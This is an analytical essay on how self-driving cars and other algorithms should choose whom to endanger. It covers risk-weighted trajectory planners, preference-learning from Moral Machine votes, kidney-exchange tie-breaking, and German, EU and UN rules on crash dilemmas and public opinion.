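A car rarely knows that somebody will fall into a hole. It has to compare many possible paths, each of which gives several people a small chance of harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in four steps:

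1. Generate many possible paths and estimate every road user's risk on each.
2. Sort the paths into levels, from valid ones down to physically impossible ones. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if no valid path exists.
3. Calculate a cost for each path in the highest level available.
4. Follow the cheapest path for one time step, then start again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to American crash records:

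*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area)).

Here Δ*v* is a road user's share of the collision speed, and the *c*'s are constants, one of which depends on where the impact lands. The lighter party gets the larger share. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's share is about 94 percent and the car's is 6 percent. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate fit because they have no bodywork to protect them.

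The risk part of the cost, Geisslinger and colleagues propose, is

*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R,

where the *w*'s are weights and the four terms are as follows:

| Term | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *J*_B, "Bayes" | Average risk over all *n* road users | Lower the total |
| *J*_E, equality | Average difference in risk between two road users | Spread risk evenly |
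| *J*_M, maximin | Greatest harm to anyone, raised to a power γ ≥ 1 | Protect the worst-off |
| *J*_R, responsibility | Sum of *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is road user *i*'s responsibility (from 0 to just under 1) and *R*ᵢ their risk | Count the risk of responsible people less |

On a valid path, the car adds penalties for discomfort and lost time. If no valid path is left, it considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but they don't recommend particular weights and think society should choose them.

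The responsibility term is flawed as printed because *J*_B divides everyone's risk by *n* but *J*_R doesn't. With four road users, anyone whose responsibility exceeded one quarter would have a negative cost in these two terms, so the car would gain by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues say the car should never do this, so the formula matches their intention only if *J*_R is also divided by *n*.

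### Three pedestrians or one cyclist

Suppose a car must choose between manoeuvre A, which exposes three pedestrians to a 2 percent risk of death each, and manoeuvre B, which exposes one cyclist to a 5 percent risk. Expected deaths are 0.06 for A and 0.05 for B, so a car that minimizes expected deaths picks B, while one that minimizes the greatest individual risk picks A.

The full formula, applied to the same case, shows how these aims combine. Assume that any collision would be fatal and that the car's own occupant is safe either way, which makes five road users:

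| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, *J*_B | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Average difference, *J*_E | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Sum | 0.024 | 0.030 |

With equal weights, the car picks A. The maximin term doesn't affect the choice because it measures only the greatest possible harm, not how likely that harm is. Someone could die under either manoeuvre, so the term is 1 for both.

Suppose the cyclist faces a 10 percent chance of a collision that kills half the time, instead of a 5 percent chance of one that is certain to kill. The risk of death is still 5 percent, but with γ = 1 the maximin term for B falls to 0.5. That difference is over eighty times the gap between the sums in the table, so the car switches to B. This shows that equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. The maximin term is meant to protect the worst-off, but here it sends the car towards the person with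 the highest risk of death.

Fault can also change the car's choice. In the version where every collision is fatal, suppose the cyclist ran a red light. If *J*_R is divided by *n*, the car switches to B once the cyclist's responsibility exceeds 0.6. This is a graded form of the innocence norm, in which the cyclist's life still counts, but for less.

People in no danger can also tip the decision. Adding five bystanders whom neither manoeuvre threatens lowers the average difference in risk more for B than for A, so B's total becomes slightly lower than A's (0.0150 against 0.0153). It is hard to see why the cyclist should face a 5 percent risk of death because five safe people are standing nearby. The car's choice can therefore depend on whether it detects the bystanders.

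Unlike all of these terms, a maximum acceptable risk can rule out an option regardless of how the weights are set. With a limit of 3 percent per person, B would be ruled out as long as A was available. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt to put a number on such a limit by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport.

### What the simulations found

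Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk than the selfish planner did, and the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car because a crash hurts them more.

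Results from the simulated accidents were less clear. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, the tests left out responsibility, the part of the formula closest to the innocence norm, and so provide no evidence about it. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich said it planned to try the software on the road in a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

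By design, the planner does not use age or sex, which some official rules forbid a car to consider. It needs each road user's type, mass, speed and likely path. The harm model does not represent how many people are inside a vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user, and the "total" that the car minimizes is not really a count of lives. To assign fault, the planner calculates where each road user could legally go. If a collision would happen outside that area, it classifies that road user as responsible. The child who chases a ball into the road would count as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues give the similar example of a pedestrian who runs into the street because someone is chasing them.

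The formula weighs risks only for road users the vehicle has detected, so it leaves out a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whatever the weights. A mistake about fault would only reduce the weight given to that pedestrian's risk.

### Newer risk planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that this planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, as summarized by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. The principles conflict in this way in the case of the pedestrians and the cyclist. Such conflict alone doesn't rule the planner out, since people's own norms conflict too, but it means that how the planner resolves moral conflicts depends largely on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues left open.

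Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver doesn't know what a car overtaking through their blind spot is about to do, even if the car's own plan is certain. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

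Over 683 simulated scenarios, a car programmed to balance everyone's risk faced 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than one programmed to weigh only its own, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A car programmed to weigh only other people's risk did worst overall because it put itself in so much danger. Some improvement was to be expected, since the percentages come from the same risk estimates that the planner was designed to reduce. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it barely exist.

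*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the Bayes, equality and maximin terms but drops responsibility. Its system learns by trial and error in a simulator built on recorded American traffic, rather than comparing paths with a fixed formula on the road. It replays rare dangerous moments more often to learn from them. Li and Okhrin report that the system reduced risk compared with other versions while still driving well.

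The study assumes reliable perception. When the system estimated collision risks, it received the real future paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some noise added, which no car on the road can have. It also tracks at most four pedestrians or cyclists at a time, so it can't distinguish a group of four from a larger one. Some of its values are in the ordinary driving reward rather than the ethical formula. That reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian and 15 for leaving the road. The ethical cost adds a further reason to avoid the pedestrian, but anyone who read only the ethical formula would miss the equal penalties.

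### Learning a rule from people's choices

If society should choose the weights, one option is to estimate them from people's decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine players. They meant the system only for cases where a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

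The data describe each outcome by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of the 20 characters. The total number of characters makes a 23rd. For each player, the system estimates a list of weights **β**, so that outcome *x* scores **β**·*x*. The model's probability that the player prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

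Φ(**β**·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability using the bell curve. Equal scores give 50 percent. The system then averages all 1.3 million lists, and in an emergency the car picks the outcome with the highest score on the averaged weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given this averaged model, most common voting rules would accept the same winner. But the averaged model can choose differently from a vote among the original players, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones, as with the game's average effects. Such conflicts seem rare in the real data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

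Those figures compare one model with other models, so they don't show how well the machine matches what people want. The system estimates 23 weights for each player from an average of only about 14 choices. In tests with artificial voters and only 10 features, it picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a more careful application at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

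### How a forced choice gets into the machine

The game never let players ask for equal treatment, and the learning procedure turns that gap in the data into a rule:

1. A player who thinks sex shouldn't matter sees a man and a woman in otherwise identical situations. The player has to click on one outcome, and spares the woman.
2. The system treats the click as a preference and raises the woman's weight relative to the man's. It could represent indifference with equal weights, but only if the player's clicks pointed that way.
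3. Averaging cancels random mistakes. It doesn't cancel a slight lean that many players share.
4. The car picks the higher score, however small the margin.

The last step makes the bias much stronger. Players spared women in about 56 percent of the accidents that tested sex, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.15 points in this model, but the car would spare the woman every time, all else being equal. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, more than nine in ten chose it over favoring either sex, so very few of them would want the car to do this.

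A designer could force the weights for men and women to be equal. Noothigattu and colleagues agree that the choice of features is contentious, and ask whether gender and profession should matter at all. But *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving out a feature such as race is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting system no longer simply reflects the culture it came from. That seems right, so designers who use voting must still decide which preferences to count. A better survey would at least let people choose to treat everyone alike, and the car would then need some way to act on that choice, such as a coin toss.

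This method can express a preference about anything in the data, including numbers, age and legal crossing. Because it adds up separate scores, it can't express the rule that age matters only when everyone is crossing legally. It also requires the car to detect the most about people. A camera may tell a child from an adult, but the weights also cover doctors, executives, criminals and pregnant women. If the car mistakes a short adult for a girl, it applies the wrong weight without allowing for the chance of error. Players always knew exactly who was in front of the car, so none of them said what it should do when someone is only probably a child.

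### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Preferences do less damage if a machine applies them only after a more widely accepted rule. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built such a system for kidney patients who have a willing but incompatible donor and can swap donors with each other. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then uses weights learned from a survey only to choose between plans that reach that number, because survey respondents never compared, say, two young patients with three old ones.

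They also asked people which features should count before asking how much. In an open survey, 100 people listed things that a kidney policy ought and ought not to consider. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Then 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. The system gives each type of patient a score *p*, such that the chance of someone choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

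*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Among otherwise healthy patients, a 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103 and a 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. These scores imply that about 60 percent of people would choose the younger patient, but the software would choose the younger one every time it had to break a tie between the two. As with the car, this would turn divided public opinion into a uniform rule. These participants also couldn't choose a coin toss, unlike those in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study.

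Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of exchanges. About 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest, so even a rule that only breaks ties can have a large effect. Most of that effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match because of their blood types. Changing the size of the weights while keeping their order made little difference. This partly answers a criticism from Noothigattu and colleagues, who note that a patient preferred by 90 percent of people isn't therefore nine times as valuable to save.

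Detecting the relevant traits looks easier here because a hospital has weeks to check its records and doesn't rely on cameras. Age and cancer are well documented, but drinking before diagnosis often isn't, and a patient who knew about the weights would have a reason to understate it.

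## Official rules and the weight public opinion should carry

Geisslinger and colleagues left the choice of weights for their planner to society, and Noothigattu and colleagues meant their voting system only for cases that the law doesn't settle. In Germany and the European Union, the law now settles some choices about whom to endanger. If a self-driving car there has to endanger either a child or a pensioner, it must not take their ages into account, regardless of what Moral Machine players preferred.

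### The judgment on hijacked planes

The German rules draw on an earlier argument about aircraft. In 2005, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if nothing else could stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects in order to save others, which violates their right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the constitution. They held that this was true even if the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects life equally regardless of how long a person has left to live.

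The case for saving the most people was about as strong here as it could be, since shooting down the plane would kill few people who weren't going to die anyway. The workman on Thomson's side track, by contrast, would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. Anyone who accepts the judgment therefore seems to have good reason to object to a car that swerves into one person to save five.

The judges held, however, that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the hijackers had created the danger and could end it. This reasoning is close to the innocence norm, though it concerns deliberate killers rather than drunk boaters.

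Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, an article on crash dilemmas, why the same principle matters for cars. Human dignity implies that all people have equal worth and that nobody is interchangeable. A law that let algorithms decide between lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

### The German ethics code

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write guidelines for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the 14-member commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop. Three of its 20 rules deal with unavoidable harm.

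Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The members knew of exceptions, since hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damage to the power grid could black out a city. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

According to rule 8, nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer to a choice between one life and another. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may find that he was not culpable after considering the circumstances. The members thought that programmers could not turn such judgments, made in hindsight, into instructions written in advance. They also worried about who makes the choice, giving the example of a car on a hillside road that can avoid children playing there only by driving off the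 cliff. If a programmer has decided this case in advance, someone other than the driver has decided that the driver will die, even if the decision is right.

Rule 9 has four parts:

- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
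- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts appear to conflict. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reconciles them by distinguishing a policy from a choice between known victims. The passengers on the hijacked plane were particular people, but when engineers write a car's software, nobody knows whom it will hit. If the software lowers everyone's risk, it is at that stage in the interest even of the people it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. The reasoning is much the same as the argument that Taurek's islanders could agree in advance on a policy for their rescue ship.

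But the members required the software to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The invented town where everybody both walks and drives meets this condition, because every resident gains equally. The self-driving car that moves away from a car with five people and towards a lone driver would violate it, because it reduces expected deaths by raising the lone driver's risk. Read literally, the condition would rule out most real programs, since people who only walk and people who mostly drive will rarely benefit by the same amount.

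The members refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. They called any killing by an automated vehicle a wrong, although a manufacturer that had taken all reasonable precautions would not be liable for it, as with a faulty airbag. Yet they also thought that when several people are already in imminent danger, it is reasonable to choose the option that kills the fewest. They reached no consensus on this point and asked for more research. The distinction resembles the one between sacrificial and rescue dilemmas, and a car with failed brakes is hard to classify as either. If it is heading for five people, whether a sixth person in the next lane is "already" in danger depends on how one describes the scene.

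The position of passengers is also unclear. The members would not require car users to die for others, but they would not let car users sacrifice uninvolved people either. If the children on the hillside road count as uninvolved, the car may neither drive off the cliff nor hit them.

### The German and European laws

Germany turned part of the code into law in 2021. The federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. This section requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and makes no "further weighting" by personal features when it must endanger one life or another.

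The section leaves out the code's ban on offsetting victims, its cautious permission to reduce their number, and its protection for uninvolved people. The wording may still allow a car to count lives, because the number of people in danger is not a personal feature of any of them. The government doesn't settle the question in its explanatory notes. It ties the clause to human dignity and the right to life, and argues that a general framework for programmers is better than a list of specific dilemmas, which would always have gaps.

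The law is more specific about everyday conflicts. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it. The car must also refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor orders that would endanger road users or bystanders. A car stuck behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line would therefore need the supervisor's approval to cross the line. A car behind a slow cyclist would apparently have to stay there, since it can continue legally at the cyclist's speed. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed favoured a more flexible approach.

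As of May 2026, driverless cars could operate in Germany only in areas the authorities had approved, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). A bill then before parliament would simplify the law's terms for cars that still need a driver.

The EU has similar rules for approving driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a vehicle to give the highest priority to protecting human life. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, a protection the German law doesn't spell out. The car need not sacrifice its passenger, because it can treat both lives as equally important.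 The regulation requires vehicles to minimize risks to everyone's safety, but it contains no rule about whether five lives outweigh one.

The regulation remains in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to allow automated valet parking on a larger scale, but left these clauses unchanged. Manufacturers of other driverless vehicles could still register only 1,500 of each type a year.

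| Question | German code, 2017 | German law, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does human life come first? | Yes, before animals and property | Yes | Yes |
| May a car weigh personal features? | No | No | No |
| May it reduce the number of deaths? | Perhaps, as a general policy, but without offsetting victims | Must reduce harm, with no rule on numbers | Must minimize risk, with no rule on numbers |
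| Does it protect people who didn't create the risk? | Yes, those involved may not sacrifice them | Only from manoeuvres ordered by a supervisor | Not as such, but people outside may not rank below occupants |

### The United Nations, Britain and China

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

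The rules focus on a vehicle's overall safety. The draft of January 2026 required it to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitor their vehicles on the road. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) covers management, testing and monitoring, but includes no ranking of human life, no ban on considering personal features, and no rule about the number of people at risk or about uninvolved people.

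The drafters argued about which animals a car should take into account. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a report of a meeting in May, where an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. The German ethics commission had ranked highly developed animals below people but above ordinary property.

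Britain helped develop the UN rules and uses almost the same standard at home. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act doesn't specify whom a car should protect when it can't protect everyone. The government aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

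China is preparing mandatory national standards that add more detailed requirements to the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on a Chinese government website, says the standard had been drafted by June 2026 and was awaiting approval. Both reports describe safety requirements and user training, and the second also mentions standard test scenarios, but neither describes a rule for choosing between victims.

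A standard that compares a self-driving car with a careful driver limits how much harm the car may do but not who suffers it. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 80 to 50, but cyclists would be in more danger. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss this. The EU's clause about people outside the vehicle gives cyclists some basis to object.

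### Where the rules match what people want

Putting human life ahead of animals and property is uncontroversial, and players of the Moral Machine mostly agreed with it. The ban on using personal features to decide whom to save also fits what most people say about sex, fitness and social status when a survey lets them choose equal treatment. On these points, the German and European rules are closer to public opinion than the game's forced choices suggested.

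Official rules and public opinion may conflict over age. When Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German code in 2018, they found that rule 9 conflicted with players' strong preference for sparing the young. Results from the later surveys differ on whether most people would program a car that way, so the conflict could be large or small. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the ethics commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. The interview's headline is "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

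The clash is also limited, because the German law and the EU regulation forbid weighing people by age only when the car has to endanger one life or another. The car can still slow down near a school or leave more room for a child, who is more likely to run into the road. Under the EU regulation, a car should consider how vulnerable road users are when it tries to avoid or soften a collision. Precautions like these would probably save far more children than a rule about whom to hit.

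Most people want a car to save the larger group, while the laws neither clearly require nor clearly forbid it. Public opinion and the official rules differ most on fault. Fault dominated people's judgments in the boating experiments, and a slim majority of Bigman and Gray's American respondents wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law, but none of the official texts ranks people by fault.

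The German rule protects people who take no part in creating the risk, whereas the innocence norm protects people who have not behaved badly. Even a careful driver takes part in creating the risk, but a drunk man asleep on the pavement does not, so a car may not sacrifice him to save its blameless passenger. The rule is closer to McMahan's view that a driver becomes responsible for a threat just by choosing to drive. It is uncertain whether fault counts as a "personal feature". If it does, a planner that gives less weight to people responsible for a danger, as Geisslinger and colleagues proposed, would be unlawful whenever lives conflict.

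### Reasons to consult the public

Awad and colleagues argued in 2018 that even a crash rule that all ethicists accepted would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use self-driving cars. This practical argument can be strong if, as Bonnefon and colleagues feared, an unpopular rule would put people off safer cars. But it supports consulting public opinion only as far as opinion affects what people do, such as whether they use the cars.

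A better argument for consulting the public is fairness. A self-driving car's software distributes risk among people who never agreed to it, including pedestrians who will never buy or ride in such a car. They have a claim to be heard because they could be killed, and engineers at a car company have no special right to decide for them. This argument supports asking everyone exposed to the risk, whereas the Moral Machine surveyed only people who chose to take part.

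Opinion surveys can also reveal considerations that experts have missed. Chen and Xie accept that survey data cannot establish moral truths but think it can identify what a designer should consider. For example, the strong reaction to drunk boaters doesn't prove that fault should matter, but a government that ignores fault should be able to explain why.

### Reasons not to let opinion decide

In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), John Harris rejects every step of the reasoning he finds behind the Moral Machine. As he reconstructs it, researchers first find out what the public prefers and present the result as popular acceptance. They then treat that acceptance as a moral licence and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

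The step from public acceptance to permission looks weakest. If five people vote that a sixth should die for their benefit, the vote doesn't give them permission to kill him. "Most people prefer that cars spare executives" implies "cars should spare executives" only if cars should do whatever most people prefer. That is itself a moral claim, and the example is a good reason to reject it. Harris's criticism applies better to the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues than to the 2018 paper, where Awad and colleagues said that policymakers need not follow the public.

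A majority's view is good evidence of what is right if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, according to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. With 101 such people, each with a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. But if each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Nobody can check which case applies to moral questions, because there is no answer key to compare people's judgments with. People who share a prejudice also don't judge independently, so millions of votes to spare executives over homeless people may add little evidence beyond the first thousand.

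Hubert Etienne, in *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), argues that methods for combining preferences are the wrong tool for ethical decisions, and warns against the voting system in particular. He also argues that the Moral Machine game narrowed public debate about self-driving cars to crash dilemmas. The laws partly support this second criticism, since they devote only a few lines to choosing between victims and many pages to testing, supervision and data.

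Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a broader argument about AI systems, summarized in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They consider three ways to give a system values: crowdsourcing them, training on human feedback, and writing principles for it to follow. Where reasonable people disagree, they argue, none of these methods gives us enough reason to believe the system's controversial answers are right, or makes those answers politically legitimate. This is a problem for critics of opinion surveys too, because if a vote can't settle whether a car should save a child before an old man, neither can a list of principles written by a company.

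Opinion also shifts with how the question is framed. Support for diverting the mine train fell when Chen and Xie mentioned the robot's engineers. The researchers had suspected that people might judge programmers more strictly because programmers, unlike someone at the scene, have time to reflect. If so, the lower figure could be more relevant to a designer, but a government would need a reason from outside the survey to choose it.

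The German route suggests a more defensible division of labour. Experts proposed rules, an elected parliament adopted some of them, and a constitutional court can strike down a law that violates the rights of a minority. Voters influence which rules parliament adopts, but they can't use that influence to deny anyone equal worth. That leaves many questions open, such as how much extra risk a lone driver should bear to protect a full minibus. Constitutions don't specify the amount, and public views seem to deserve more weight on such questions than on whether men and women count equally.

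### Deliberation and warnings of backlash

People often respond to criticism of surveys by proposing to inform participants before asking for their views. In a deliberative poll, organizers draw a random sample of residents, give them balanced material, let them question experts and one another, and record their views before and after. For self-driving cars, the sample could include cyclists and people who can't drive. Participants could choose equal treatment, but they would then have to say what the car should do.

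Some evidence suggests that structured reflection changes answers, since people who reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance became more willing to save the most lives. This doesn't show that the new answers are better. Organizers also choose the briefing material, and if a mention of engineers can move opinion, a day of presentations could move it further. A group of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a narrow majority in the group would be weak evidence of what the country thinks. Deliberation can make public opinion better informed and more representative, but it doesn't give a majority the right to impose its preference.

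Governments could instead use surveys only to predict how people will react. Awad and colleagues made this kind of prediction when they warned that people would be angry if a car sacrificed a child under rules that gave children no special status. A useful forecast would need different questions from those in the game. Reactions depend on how a crash turned out and on whether the car was programmed to target its victims, so researchers should ask about a specific crash and the rule behind it. Even then, the forecast could be wrong because, as Huang found, a law can shift people's moral views.

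A government that expects public anger doesn't have to give in to it. If German officials expect outrage the first time a driverless car hits a child instead of an adult, they could change the rule on age. They could also keep it, publish their reasons before the crash happens, and require the cars to drive more slowly wherever children are likely to be.
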